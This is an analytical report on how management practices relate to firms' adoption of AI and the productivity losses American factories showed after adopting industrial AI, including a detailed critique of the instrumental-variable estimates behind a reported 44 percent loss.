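Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and the firm's score is the average. The World Management Survey, which covers many countries, uses interviews instead. The interviewer scores managers without their knowledge and without knowing how well the firm is doing. The World Management Survey's *Original Papers* reports that firms with higher scores tend to be more productive and profitable, and to survive longer. But the scores measure routines, not judgement, so a firm can score well while pursuing foolish targets.

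These routines may matter more for AI than for other equipment because someone has to check an AI tool's output and act on it. Coyle and colleagues point out that models become less accurate as conditions change and that language models can give inconsistent answers. Suppose the insurer starts selling a new type of policy, and the share of claims its AI tool gets wrong rises from 2 to 6 percent. If staff check 200 finished claims a month, they can expect to find 12 mistakes instead of 4. Without such checks, the insurer may learn of the problem from customer complaints.

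Finding mistakes helps only if someone responds to them. A response is more likely when a named manager is responsible for meeting a target of at most 3 percent mistakes. Letting claims handlers decide for themselves can make the response faster, because a handler who sees the tool misreading flood claims can stop using it for those claims without waiting for head office. Firms also have to keep these routines going during the changeover, which some older American factories failed to do.

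### Management scores and AI use in Britain

Coyle and colleagues matched British firms' management scores from 2020 with their use of AI in 2023. Nine percent of firms used AI, and half said it did not apply to their business. The main analysis covers 1,292 firms and compares those that used AI with those that considered it relevant to their business but had not tried it. It controls for size, industry, age, region and past labour productivity.

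Firms with a management score 0.1 higher in 2020 were 2.6 percentage points more likely to use AI in 2023. This difference is modest, given that about a third of the firms in this comparison used AI. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 4.7 points. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily, averaging 0.61 among AI users and 0.59 among the others.

The table also gives the corresponding estimates for the other technologies, which serve as placebos. The last column counts firms that called a technology "not applicable" as non-users instead of leaving them out.

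| Technology | Approximate share using it in the main comparison | Change in probability of use for a score 0.1 higher | Same, counting "not applicable" firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32% | +2.6 points | +2.1 points |
| Cloud computing | 93% | +1.2 points | +3.0 points |
| Robots | 40% | −0.2 points | +0.7 points |
| Specialised software | 93% | +0.1 points | +3.0 points |
| Specialised equipment | 89% | +0.2 points | +1.6 points |

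In the main comparison, management scores do not predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment. This suggests that good managers do not simply buy more of every technology, and Coyle and colleagues conclude that AI makes particular demands on management.

However, robots are the only strong placebo, because about nine in ten firms in the comparisons for software, equipment and cloud computing already used the technology. The score still predicted cloud use, and the difference between the AI and cloud estimates is small enough to be due to chance.

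A bigger doubt comes from the last column, where the researchers count "not applicable" firms as non-users. There, management scores predict the use of all five technologies, and they predict the use of software and cloud computing more strongly than AI. The right comparison depends on why firms answered "not applicable". An accountancy firm that says robots don't apply to it is probably correct, but a firm that said the same about AI in 2023 may not have thought of a use that a better-managed firm might have. Leaving such firms out could hide part of management's effect.

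AI was also much newer to most firms than the other technologies. Coyle and colleagues acknowledge that well-managed firms may be quicker to try anything new. If so, the link should fade as AI spreads. Consistent with this, they also find that among the 849 firms that had used or only tested AI, those with higher scores were no more likely to have gone beyond testing, though the estimate is imprecise. Good management may therefore have led firms to try AI without helping them put it to work.

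### Which practices matter most?

Coyle and colleagues also tested the four parts of the score separately. Firms with a KPI score 0.1 higher were 2.2 percentage points more likely to use AI, and those with a targets score 0.1 higher were 1.7 points more likely. The estimates for continuous improvement and employment practices were 1.0 and 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers conclude that monitoring, in which they include KPIs and targets, matters most.

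This ranking is uncertain. When the researchers controlled for how many kinds of data analysis a firm used, the estimate for KPIs fell to 1.4 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the estimate for targets held up. When they used management scores from 2023, continuous improvement had the strongest link with AI. The evidence for targets is therefore the most consistent. Coyle and colleagues also mention another possible explanation, that firms which already watch their staff closely may want AI for surveillance.

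Among 574 firms with several sites, those in which only head office could decide to introduce new products were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI than those whose individual sites could decide, given the same management score. AI use did not clearly differ by who hired staff or whether sites needed approval to spend more than £1,000 on equipment.

Coyle and colleagues suggest that people close to the work are better at spotting uses for AI. But firms that made product decisions locally were also more likely to use robots, so the pattern is not unique to AI. It could also reflect the kind of business. Each site in a franchise, for example, may experiment with products and technology for reasons unrelated to how head office delegates decisions.

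All these results concern adoption. The study did not test whether well-managed or decentralised firms gained more from AI than other firms that used it.

### Employers who encourage AI use

For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 21,000 people in the United States and six European countries in January and February 2026. Forty-three percent of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, while the European shares ranged from 26 percent in Italy to 36 percent in Britain.

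The survey asked employees whether their employer rewarded good performance, promoted people for performance over length of service, and acted when someone consistently performed poorly. Bick and colleagues combined the answers into an index of personnel practices. Workers whose employers scored one standard deviation higher were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI.

The index no longer predicted AI use once Bick and colleagues controlled for employers' encouragement, AI tools and training. Firms that reward performance also tend to encourage AI use and pay for the tools, and this seems to explain the link. If the link arose because ambitious workers looked for faster tools when their pay depended on results, the index should still have predicted use among workers who received the same support from their employer.

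Encouragement from employers was the strongest predictor of AI use. Among workers whose employer provided neither training nor a tool, 47 percent of those encouraged to use AI had adopted it, compared with 10 percent of those who were not. Adoption was 21 percent among workers whose employer provided only a tool. Training did not predict use after the researchers controlled for encouragement and tool provision. Encouragement also ranked first in the Danish survey.

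Encouragement also helps explain why Americans use AI more. Forty-two percent of American employees had both encouragement and a tool, compared with 17 percent in France and 16 percent in Italy. The researchers estimate that differences in encouragement account for about 80 percent of the average gap in use between the United States and the six European countries.

That figure probably overstates how much a manager could achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Employers are more likely to promote AI where it suits the work, and controls for occupation and industry account for this only roughly. Workers who already use AI may also be more likely to notice or remember their employer's encouragement. A firm could test encouragement as it would test training, by introducing it in a random half of its departments.

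### Hiring from flat and lean firms

Firms can also acquire knowledge about AI by hiring people who have used it elsewhere. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace which firms 3,502 listed companies had hired their AI workers from. They found that companies were more productive when these workers came from firms where AI staff made up a larger share of the workforce.

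The gain seemed to depend on how the previous employer was organised. It was concentrated among companies that hired from "flat" firms, which have few layers of management for their size, or "lean" firms, which build trial versions of a product and test them on customers. When the researchers considered both measures together, only flatness was still linked to the gain. They argue that AI workers in flat firms do more varied jobs and so learn more skills they can use elsewhere.

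The measures of flat and lean firms are rough. Wang and colleagues define flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of levels they can identify from job titles, up to a maximum of 12 levels. A company with 12,000 employees and 12 levels scores 1,000, while a startup with ten employees and two levels scores 5, so the measure may mostly reflect size. The reported values also go no higher than 12. They look more like counts of levels than of employees per level, so it is unclear what the estimate captures. The researchers identify lean firms by counting job descriptions with words such as "experimentation" and "validation", which are also common in ordinary laboratories.

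Even if the result is right, it concerns the firm that the workers left. Wang and colleagues also advise companies to flatten their own hierarchies, but they did not test whether AI workers achieve more after joining a flatter firm.

### Earlier tests of whether management pays

Better evidence on returns comes from studies of ordinary computers. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012) found in *Americans Do I.T. Better* that American multinationals operating in Europe got more productivity from information technology than other multinationals did. The productivity of a European establishment's computers rose after an American multinational took it over, but not after a multinational from elsewhere took over a similar establishment.

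The researchers attribute most of the American advantage to tougher personnel management, meaning how firms reward, promote and dismiss people. Bick and colleagues asked workers about much the same practices, but the takeover study measures gains and not just use, so it is reasonable evidence that management and computers were complements. However, the buyers chose which establishments to acquire, and American buyers may have been better at picking ones that were about to improve.

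*Does Management Matter*, a 2013 article by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, reports an experiment in India in which randomly chosen textile plants received free consulting on management practices. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year, as quality and efficiency improved and the plants held less inventory. Within three years, the firms had opened more plants. They had not made these profitable changes earlier mainly because they lacked information. The sample was only 17 firms, according to *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action.

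An earlier version of the paper (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) adds that the plants used computers more, because the new practices required them to collect and analyse data. Decision-making also became less centralised. Better management can therefore lead firms to use more technology, which makes a causal reading of the British results more plausible. But the practices the consultants recommended all but required a computer, so better management would not necessarily increase AI use in the same way.

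The Indian plants became more productive without any AI, so a badly managed firm has good reason to improve its management before buying an AI tool, or even without buying one. Because the experiment did not involve AI, it cannot show that AI and good management are complements.

### Local discretion or central direction?

Advocates of local discretion argue that useful applications of AI depend on details head office cannot see. A claims handler knows which letters take longest to write and which customers are likely to dispute a decision. The British results on product development support this view, as does evidence from the 1990s that computers and decentralised work complemented each other in large American firms.

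The argument for central direction is that many uses of AI affect other departments, as the supermarket's ice cream order did. Central staff are also better placed to set access rights and connect data systems, and in the survey of workers, employers provided the encouragement and tools. In *Adoption, implementation, alignment*, a summary of research on digital investment by British firms, Roper and Velu (2026) conclude that the largest gains come when technology, processes, incentives and decision rights fit together. In one survey, however, 42 percent of firms had no formal investment plan.

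Suppose an insurer has ten branches, and trying a new use for AI costs 3 units per branch. One idea in five works, and a successful idea is worth 5 units a year to each branch that uses it.

| Who decides | Cost of trials and installation | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Head office imposes one idea on every branch | 30 | 10 |
| Each branch tries its own idea and keeps the results to itself | 30 | 10 |
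| Each branch tries its own idea and head office spreads the two that work | 84 | 100 |

Neither central control nor local discretion does well alone. Head office has a one-in-five chance of gaining 50 units a year, while local discretion helps two branches on average. The large gain comes from spreading the successful ideas to the other nine branches, which costs another 54 units. Head office could instead test its own ideas one at a time in a single branch. That would be cheaper but slower, and head office might never think of the best ideas. The example assumes that an idea that works in one branch works in all of them.

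To spread the right ideas, head office has to know which trials succeeded. It cannot compare them if one branch counts drafted claims and another counts settled ones. Common performance measures may therefore increase the benefit of letting branches make their own decisions. Coyle and colleagues similarly warn that local experiments may never spread without structured monitoring, but they did not test whether the two work better together.

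Some research suggests that decentralised firms start using new technology more easily, while centralised ones may be better at implementing it. If so, a firm could let branches choose what to try and give head office more say once a use has worked well. Decisions that are hard to reverse or that affect other departments need central approval from the start. For example, a branch can safely decide by itself to have AI draft letters that an employee will read, but not to let an AI agent change customer records that every branch relies on.

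## How much productivity American factories lost after adopting AI

American factories that adopted AI before 2022 tended to lose productivity at first. McElheran and colleagues estimated the loss in three ways. Two of their methods give a loss of between 1 and 2 percent for a typical difference in AI use, and these estimates are fairly credible. The third gives 44 percent, but only for a small group of factories that came close to not adopting AI, so it is a poor guide to the average factory even if it is right. It also depends on an instrumental variable with serious weaknesses.

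All three concern industrial AI, which is AI used to make physical goods. Examples include cameras that spot faulty parts and software that predicts breakdowns. The data on AI use end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so they can't show how generative AI affects factories.

### The plants and the firms

For 2021, the US Census Bureau added questions about AI to a survey of how manufacturing plants are managed. According to the bureau's *Methodology*, the survey was mandatory, went to about 53,500 plants and had a response rate of 67.6 percent. McElheran and colleagues analysed about 28,500 plants and matched their answers with records of sales, staff, materials and machinery. The average plant had 170 employees, was 29 years old and made a yearly profit of $11 million.

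*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 22.8 percent of American plants used any AI in 2021. The true share was probably lower, because the survey behind the estimate covered mostly larger businesses, and small companies use AI less. The Census Bureau did not survey about 187,000 small and medium-sized companies with a single plant, and its description of the method states that the results do not represent them. The paper nevertheless weights its adoption figures to represent all of the roughly 300,000 American plants.

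A second dataset covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms, with an average of 344 employees. It combines the full manufacturing censuses of 2012 and 2017 with a survey of the technology each firm used in 2017, and uses tax records to track the same firms to 2021. The technology survey covered only particular technologies, such as machine vision and voice recognition. The plant survey also covered what AI was used for, so it counts more plants as AI users. By its broader definition, 23 percent of plants used AI in 2021, compared with 13 percent by the narrower one.

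### What one standard deviation of AI use means

McElheran and colleagues combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use. The answers covered six business functions, including quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and several technologies, including machine vision and AI-enabled robots. Each answer counted as 1 if the plant relied on AI and 0 otherwise, including when the plant was only testing the technology.

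The researchers then standardised each answer by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much plants' answers differ. They added up the results and standardised the total, so the index has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

This method gives rare uses more weight. Suppose 10 percent of plants use AI for maintenance and 2 percent use speech recognition. The standard deviations are √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.30 and √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14. Using AI for maintenance adds 1 ÷ 0.30, or 3.3 points, to a plant's total, and using speech recognition adds 1 ÷ 0.14, or 7.1 points, even though speech recognition may matter much less to production.

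The loss of 1.33 percent is for each standard deviation of AI use, not for having AI rather than not having it. If 23 percent of plants use AI, the average user can score at most 1 ÷ √(0.23 × 0.77), or 2.4, standard deviations above a non-user. The average user was therefore at most about 3 percent less productive than a comparable plant without AI.

### Three estimates of the loss

The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

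| Comparison | Data | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar plants, with many controls | Plants in 2021 | 1.33% lower TFP | About 0 to 2.7% lower |
| Each firm with its own past | Firms in 2012 and 2017 | 1.9% lower value added | 0.9 to 2.8% lower |
| Instrument | Plants in 2021 | 44% lower TFP | 13 to 65% lower |

The first estimate changes sign as McElheran and colleagues add controls. Before they account for size, plants with one standard deviation more AI have about 10 percent higher value added. Controlling for spending on computers and cloud services reduces this gap to 8 percent. Comparing plants of similar size in the same industry reduces it to below 1 percent, and adding controls for management, education and age leaves it at roughly zero.

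A clear loss appears only when the researchers also control for machinery and other capital. Plants with more AI produced about as much per worker as similar plants, but they needed more capital to do so. Using the formula given at the start and a capital weight of 0.3, this works out to about 3 percent more capital per worker for each standard deviation of AI. A manager who tracked only output per employee would probably not have noticed the loss.

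Differences in plants' past performance complicate this comparison. McElheran and colleagues found no sign that more successful plants adopted more AI. If anything, plants with higher labour productivity in 2019 used less AI in 2021, although that result could be due to chance. The researchers find this reassuring, but if struggling plants were more likely to try AI, AI users would have been less productive in 2021 even if AI had no effect.

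The second estimate addresses part of this concern by comparing each firm with its own past. McElheran and colleagues assume that no firm used AI in production in 2012, so any AI in use in 2017 was new. Firms that adopted more of it had sales 2.6 percent lower and value added 1.9 percent lower than expected from their own past and the general trend. Their profits also seem to have fallen by about $4 million, compared with an average of $19.5 million, but this estimate is imprecise.

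This comparison can still mislead if something else changed in those five years. A firm that was losing customers and bought AI to cut its costs would count as evidence against AI. Mistakes in the survey answers make the estimate too small, as does including firms that adopted AI early in the period and had several years to recover. Still, two datasets and two quite different methods both give a loss of 1 to 2 percent, which is the best reason to believe the loss is real.

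### How the instrument produces a loss of 44 percent

When the plant survey asked managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, about 12 percent named a lack of AI expertise. McElheran and colleagues use the absence of this answer as their instrument. They argue that a lack of AI expertise makes adoption harder but has little to do with how well a plant is run. Most of the managers had been in their jobs for more than five years, and few companies in 2016 would have chosen a plant manager for knowledge of AI.

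The calculation for labour productivity needs two numbers. Plants that did not report a lack of expertise scored 0.0827 higher on the AI index than similar plants that did. Their log value added was 0.0639 lower, with the number of employees held constant. If the instrument affects productivity only through AI, then

effect of one standard deviation of AI = −0.0639 ÷ 0.0827 = −0.77.

The estimate of −0.77 is in logarithms, so the percentage change is e^(−0.77) − 1, or −54 percent. Controlling for capital as well changes the estimate to −0.587, which is the 44 percent fall in TFP. The estimated loss of profit, using the same method, is $11.3 million, as much as the average plant earned in a year.

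Older accounts of the study give a larger figure. In April 2025, McElheran and colleagues described the same −0.587 as a fall of about 60 percentage points, but logs approximate percentages well only for small changes. The July 2025 version already gives 44 percent. The April version also claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve, whereas the December 2025 version more cautiously presents the instrument's results as part of "a collage of evidence" and not as definitive. McElheran and colleagues presented the paper in July 2026 with the December abstract.

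### Why the large loss doesn't apply to most factories

The 44 percent applies only to marginal adopters, meaning plants that used AI but would not have done so if a lack of expertise had stood in their way. Some plants would have hired specialists or consultants if necessary, and others had no use for AI regardless of their expertise. Neither group affects the estimate. McElheran and colleagues calculate that marginal adopters made up about 3 percent of the plants.

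Compared with the average plant, these factories were 60 percent less likely to be highly digitised and 48 percent less likely to share a site with the company's headquarters. But they were 42 percent more likely to belong to a company with several plants, and somewhat more likely to spend heavily on cloud services and to take all their orders electronically. They therefore had some of the connections that AI needs but often lacked the necessary records. McElheran and colleagues suggest that poor training data and little support from head office made their losses unusually large.

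This is a sensible explanation for a loss above the average, and there is no reason to expect a well-digitised factory to lose 44 percent. But even the marginal adopters probably did not lose that much. If the instrument changed AI use only in that 3 percent of plants, they must account for the whole productivity gap of 0.0639. Their log value added would have to be 0.0639 ÷ 0.03, or 2.1, lower, a fall in labour productivity of nearly 90 percent, which few factories could survive. The instrument may also have led existing AI users to use more of it, which would spread the loss over more plants. If it did not, part of the gap has nothing to do with AI.

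### Does the instrument pass its tests?

The instrument predicts AI use. Its effect on the index is 4.8 times its standard error, for an F-statistic of about 23, above the traditional minimum of 10. Showing that the instrument affects productivity only through AI is harder, and McElheran and colleagues offer three checks.

A general shortage of skills would have made the estimated productivity loss too small. Plants that lack AI expertise may lack other skills too, which would make them less productive for reasons unrelated to AI, but the plants that reported a lack of expertise were more productive.

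Another check uses a different answer to the question about obstacles as a placebo instrument. About 6 percent of plants answered that they already used AI widely. If the question itself mechanically produced a loss, this answer should produce one too. Instead, the estimated effect on labour productivity is a gain of about 7 percent, which could be due to chance. McElheran and colleagues conclude that the question does not create the loss. Committed users may also have done better than marginal ones. But already using AI widely is more a result of adopting it than a cause, so this test is close to an ordinary comparison of heavy users with everyone else.

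The most informative check uses plants where expertise should make no difference to AI use. Job shops make small batches or single items to order, so they rarely repeat a task often enough to train a model. Companies with only one plant often lack the scale to justify the cost. As expected, the instrument did not predict AI use in either group. If it affected productivity other than through AI use, the plants that did not report a lack of expertise should still have been less productive. McElheran and colleagues found gaps of only about 2 percent in job shops and 1 percent in single-plant companies, neither statistically significant.

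These results support the instrument only weakly. Productivity could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percent lower to 4 percent higher in job shops, and from about 6.5 percent lower to 5 percent higher in single-plant companies. Both ranges include the full sample's gap of about 6 percent, so the test could easily have missed a real problem.

### What managers meant by their answers

A more basic problem may be that each plant gave only one answer to the question about obstacles, since the published shares add up to 99.8 percent. Cost accounts for 43.2 percent of answers, a lack of applications for 28.4, a lack of expertise for 12.3, employees' attitudes for 9.4, no obstacles for 5.5 and uncertain regulation for 1.0.

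If so, a plant that "did not report a lack of expertise" may still have had none but named another obstacle, which in four cases out of five was cost or the lack of a use for AI. The instrument then compares plants held back by a lack of expertise with plants held back mostly by money or by the nature of their work. A manager who names expertise has probably found a use for AI and thinks the plant can afford it, so such plants may be more productive anyway.

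Even a small difference of this kind would distort the estimate greatly, because the method divides it by 0.0827, which multiplies it by about 12. If plants that named expertise were 1 percent more productive for reasons unrelated to AI, the method would show a loss of about 11 percent from AI even if AI had no effect. The controls for management, education and technology reduce this risk, but they would have to remove almost all of the difference for the estimate to be reliable.

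Plants that already used AI widely create another problem for the instrument. They make up about 6 percent of the plants that did not report a lack of expertise, and they score 0.6 higher on the AI index than other plants. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.038, nearly half of the 0.0827 difference in AI use on which the instrument relies. For these plants, wide use of AI explains the manager's answer, whereas the instrument requires the answer to explain AI use.

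The marginal adopters may still have lost productivity. A factory with poor records and little outside help could well lose a lot of output in its first years with AI. But the 44 percent figure is too uncertain to use in a budget. A manager planning an AI project would do better to start from the smaller estimates and then check whether the plant resembles the marginal adopters.

### Did the factories recover?

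McElheran and colleagues followed the 55,000 firms from 2017 to 2021 and found that those already using AI at the start grew more. For each additional standard deviation of AI use in 2017, employment grew by 0.8 percent more over the four years, revenue by 0.5 percent more and labour productivity by 0.3 percent more. The extra jobs are notable because employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 percent in the same period. Young firms gained considerably more than old ones.

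Value added had fallen by 1.9 percent by 2017. At the later growth rate of 0.3 percent every four years, a firm would need more than 20 years to recover that loss. This estimate is rough because the later rate is based on sales per worker, not value added, and growth might speed up. But up to 2021, the data show only a partial recovery. Productivity had not yet risen above its starting level, which a full J-curve requires.

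Even the partial recovery is uncertain, because the three growth figures don't fit together. If revenue grew by an extra 0.5 percent and employment by an extra 0.8 percent, revenue per worker should have fallen by about 0.3 or 0.4 percent, but the study reports a rise of that size. The likely reason is that each calculation controls for the 2017 level of a different measure, which is employment, sales or sales per worker, depending on whose growth is being calculated. A result whose sign depends on this choice is weak evidence, so it is safer to conclude that early adopters grew than that they became more productive.

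The comparison also leaves out firms that closed before 2021. Suppose ten firms adopt AI. Nine grow by 2 percent, and the tenth goes bankrupt but would have shrunk by 16 percent if it had survived. The survivors' average growth is 2 percent, but the average for all ten would have been 0.2 percent. If ten similar firms without AI all survived and grew by 1 percent, the adopters would seem to be ahead although they had done worse. Comparing how many adopters and non-adopters closed would show how serious this problem is.

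Selection also makes it hard to attribute later growth to AI, because firms that used it in production as early as 2017 were unusual and some would have grown quickly anyway. The pandemic may have widened the gap between adopters and other firms, since those with good digital systems could adapt more easily in 2020. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of later growth are less reliable than those of the initial loss and are probably too favourable. They also don't know when each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasted.

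### Why other studies find gains

Several European studies report that AI raised productivity, but some of them conflict with the American results less than they seem to. *Does Artificial Intelligence benefit UK businesses?* (2023) finds that British firms with AI had 35 percent higher labour productivity, but warns that hidden differences between firms probably inflate this figure. The study lacked data on when firms adopted AI, so it could not compare their productivity before and after adoption. American plants with more AI also looked more productive until McElheran and colleagues compared them with plants of the same size and industry.

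The gains found in other studies are harder to explain away. Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2023) found that AI raised productivity at German firms, even after they used instrumental variables to correct for selection. Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026) report a positive estimate for Italy. Aldasoro and colleagues, in the European study described earlier, estimated an average gain in labour productivity of 4 percent.

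Different instruments can produce opposite estimates that are both correct, because they measure the effect of AI on different firms. The estimate by Aldasoro and colleagues, which uses adoption by similar American firms as its instrument, mainly reflects the kinds of firms that often adopt AI, which tend to be innovative and well managed. The estimate for American factories mainly reflects plants with poor digital records. If AI helps prepared firms and harms unprepared ones, the two estimates should differ in this way.

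The studies also count different things as AI. Aldasoro and colleagues included big data analytics, whereas McElheran and colleagues measured predictive analytics separately, defining it as statistical forecasting that doesn't learn by itself. In 2021, 65 percent of American plants used predictive analytics. These older tools disrupt production less, and firms have had longer to learn how to profit from them, so a study that includes them should find a better average result.

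Industry probably matters too, because changing one step on a production line can disrupt the steps around it. McElheran and colleagues found signs of such disruption in plants that adopted AI, including more unfinished goods, more robots and fewer workers. The positive European estimates that cover services as well as manufacturing may therefore be weak evidence about factories.

Differences in how studies control for capital could explain part of the remaining disagreement. McElheran and colleagues find the American loss only after they account for each plant's machinery, which many company datasets record badly or not at all. Without good data on capital, output that came from extra equipment would look like an effect of AI. Capital controls cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the American plants showed no gain in labour productivity even before machinery was accounted for.

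McElheran and colleagues think the size of the firms studied also matters, because large listed companies have data, specialists and scale that ordinary plants lack. The newest American evidence gives this little support. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which uses data up to 2025, finds no meaningful productivity gains even among the country's largest listed companies. Its suggested explanations include bottlenecks elsewhere in the company and slow adjustment.

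## What goes wrong on the factory floor and which plants avoid it

An AI tool can do its job well and still disrupt a factory, because each production step relies on a steady supply of parts from the step before. A hypothetical factory cuts 100 gears an hour, inspects them and assembles them into gearboxes. A human inspector rejects two or three an hour. The factory replaces the inspector with an AI camera, which makes fewer mistakes overall. But on sunny afternoons the camera misclassifies glare as scratches and rejects 40 gears in an hour. The assembly line then runs short of gears while someone rechecks the rejects.

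The manager could prevent this by keeping 400 inspected gears in front of the assembly line, but that ties up money and delays the discovery of faults. Assembly uses 100 gears an hour, so each gear would wait four hours. If the cutting machine started making the teeth too short and the camera couldn't detect it, the assemblers would find out only after the machine had made 400 bad gears. With a stock of 20, they would find out after 12 minutes.

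The factory might then buy a robot to place gears under the camera, and later reassign or dismiss the inspector. If the inspector used to review the previous day's rejects with the machine operators every morning, that meeting may stop too. Each decision seems reasonable, but the factory ends up with more stock, more machinery and fewer people who know why parts fail.

McElheran and colleagues think that disruption of this kind, and not just unrecorded investment, explains why American factories lost productivity after adopting AI.

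### Which links researchers have measured

McElheran and colleagues estimated how AI affected unfinished goods, robots and staff. Their instrument, which they also used to estimate the 44 percent loss, is based on whether managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more AI use.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
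| Work-in-progress inventory | Up $2.9 million | Up $0.1 million to $5.7 million |
| Industrial robots | Up 0.41 log points, or 51% | Up 5 to 117% |
| Employees | Down 0.56 log points, or 43% | Down 8 to 64% |

For the average plant, 43 percent is about 73 of 170 jobs. A 51 percent increase in robots is less than one extra machine, because the average plant has 1.7. The inventory figure is the change during the year, which averaged $445,000 across all plants.

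These estimates have the same weaknesses as the 44 percent estimate. They apply only to marginal adopters, and the method multiplies small differences between plants by about 12. Plants that did not name a lack of expertise had roughly $240,000 more unfinished goods, 3.5 percent more robots and 4.5 percent fewer employees than similar plants that did. The direction of each effect is therefore more believable than its size.

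Each estimate also has its own problem. The index of AI use counts AI-enabled robots, so a plant that buys one scores higher on both AI and robots. The inventory and robot estimates compare plants with the same number of employees, but the employment estimate can't do this because employment is the outcome, so plants that named a lack of expertise may have been larger. In 2021, many manufacturers had half-finished goods waiting for scarce parts, which would distort the inventory estimate if the shortages hit AI users harder than other plants.

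The rest of the chain is inference, because the survey did not record whether AI made the flow of parts uneven, why stocks grew or which change came first. A plant might build up stock as a deliberate buffer, or because a new machine keeps breaking down. The data also don't show whether the employees who left were inspectors or office staff, or whether they chose to leave.

Case studies give more detail, though each covers only one site. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes an inspection station at a factory of the kitchen-appliance maker Silverline, where a camera checks for defects and a robot arm works alongside people. The engineers had to deal with factory lighting, safety, incompatible software and unreliable AI. After working with the station, operators scored 2.88 on a measure of readiness for new technology, compared with 3.18 for manual inspection.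 Whether the station pays for itself depends on the factory's mix of products and volumes, how the training data is maintained and whether operators accept the station.

AI-based predictive maintenance created extra work for plant operators at a German carmaker. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) examines its use in a chassis division with about 1,500 staff, based on company documents and four interviews. The operators already started and stopped the equipment, prepared production runs, kept parts supplied and did basic repairs. They now also had to decide whether each AI warning mattered, and sometimes negotiate a time for the repair. The warnings burdened the operators and risked eroding their trust in the system, which could leave the firm with a tool that nobody uses.

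### Why AI can clash with lean production

Lean production, which Toyota pioneered, keeps stocks low so that faults show up quickly, and relies on workers to report them. A worker who needs more parts sends a card to the previous step, and a worker who finds a fault uses a cord or a light to call for help. The factory responds to orders and problems as they arise, so it needs few forecasts and little computing.

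Industrial AI mostly makes predictions, so it fits more easily into factories that forecast demand, produce goods in advance and hold stock in case the forecast is wrong. McElheran and colleagues cite a 1988 model by Milgrom and Roberts in which manufacturers do best by specialising in either producing to order or producing for stock. A lean factory that adds forecasts and buffer stock could therefore end up with a mixture that works worse than either approach.

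AI could also interrupt the way a factory learns. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied a large carmaker's assembly plant. Workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used these notes, engineers' reports and quality audits to change how the plant made cars. Workers were important in passing on what the plant learned, but they did not retain most of it. McElheran and colleagues explain that this knowledge became part of the plant's equipment and procedures.

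A plant like this could lose knowledge in two ways. If it dismisses the workers who notice problems, it keeps its existing procedures but stops improving them. If it keeps the workers but takes down the whiteboards, one worker's discovery may never reach the next shift. An AI camera can count scratched doors more accurately than a person, but it won't show that the scratches come from a trolley with a loose wheel.

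Levitt and colleagues did not study AI, so the clash is a hypothesis, and evidence from AI adoption in American plants is mixed. In 2021, plants that already used predictive analytics used considerably more AI, while those that relied on simple summaries of past data, such as dashboards, used slightly less. Both patterns fit the idea that AI suits factories organised around prediction.

However, plants with more routines for monitoring production and setting targets also used slightly more AI, and McElheran and colleagues confirm this link in their companion paper on adoption. If AI clashed badly with structured management everywhere, these plants would probably have avoided it, unless their managers failed to foresee the trouble. But structured management is only a rough measure of lean production, since a factory can review its targets every day and still hold large stocks of unfinished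 goods.

### Why older plants lose more

Most of the loss occurs at plants more than 25 years old. McElheran and colleagues used the instrument to estimate effects separately by age and found that TFP fell by about 65 percent at these older plants, with no clear change at younger ones. The 65 percent figure is as hard to believe as the 44 percent, and the instrument is weaker for older plants, with an F-statistic just under the traditional minimum of 10.

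Better evidence comes from the 55,000 firms that McElheran and colleagues compared with their own past, without the instrument. Between 2012 and 2017, one standard deviation more AI changed a firm's value added by approximately

7.9 percent − 3.1 percent × ln(age of the firm in years).

By this formula, AI raises value added in firms younger than about 13 years and lowers it in older ones. The table shows the results for firms of four ages, along with results from similar formulas for their growth from 2017 to 2021.

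| Firm's age | Value added, 2012–2017 | Extra revenue growth, 2017–2021 | Extra growth in revenue per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.9% | +1.1% |
| 10 years | +0.8% | +1.2% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.4% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | −0.2% | 0.0% |

A typical 50-year-old firm therefore lost twice as much as a 25-year-old one and had not begun to recover by 2021. Young firms probably did less well than the table suggests, because they close more often than old ones and the comparison includes only firms that survived.

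McElheran and colleagues suggest that older producers have more to lose because they have spent decades learning to use their existing equipment well, and some of that experience becomes useless when the process changes. Older factories may also have machines that record less data, which would make AI less useful even if their experience still applied.

### Do lost management routines explain the damage?

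Older plants also seem to lose management routines. For each standard deviation of AI use, management scores fell by about 0.71 standard deviations at older plants and rose by about 0.12 at younger ones, a difference of 0.83.

McElheran and colleagues conclude that older plants abandoned useful practices, especially performance reviews by employees who aren't managers and efforts to make production targets widely known. With more AI, the score for performance reviews rose by 0.17 at younger plants and fell by 0.11 at older ones. The score for awareness of targets rose by 0.25 at younger plants and fell by only 0.04 at older ones, which suggests that older plants mostly failed to make an improvement that younger plants made, rather than abandoning the practice.

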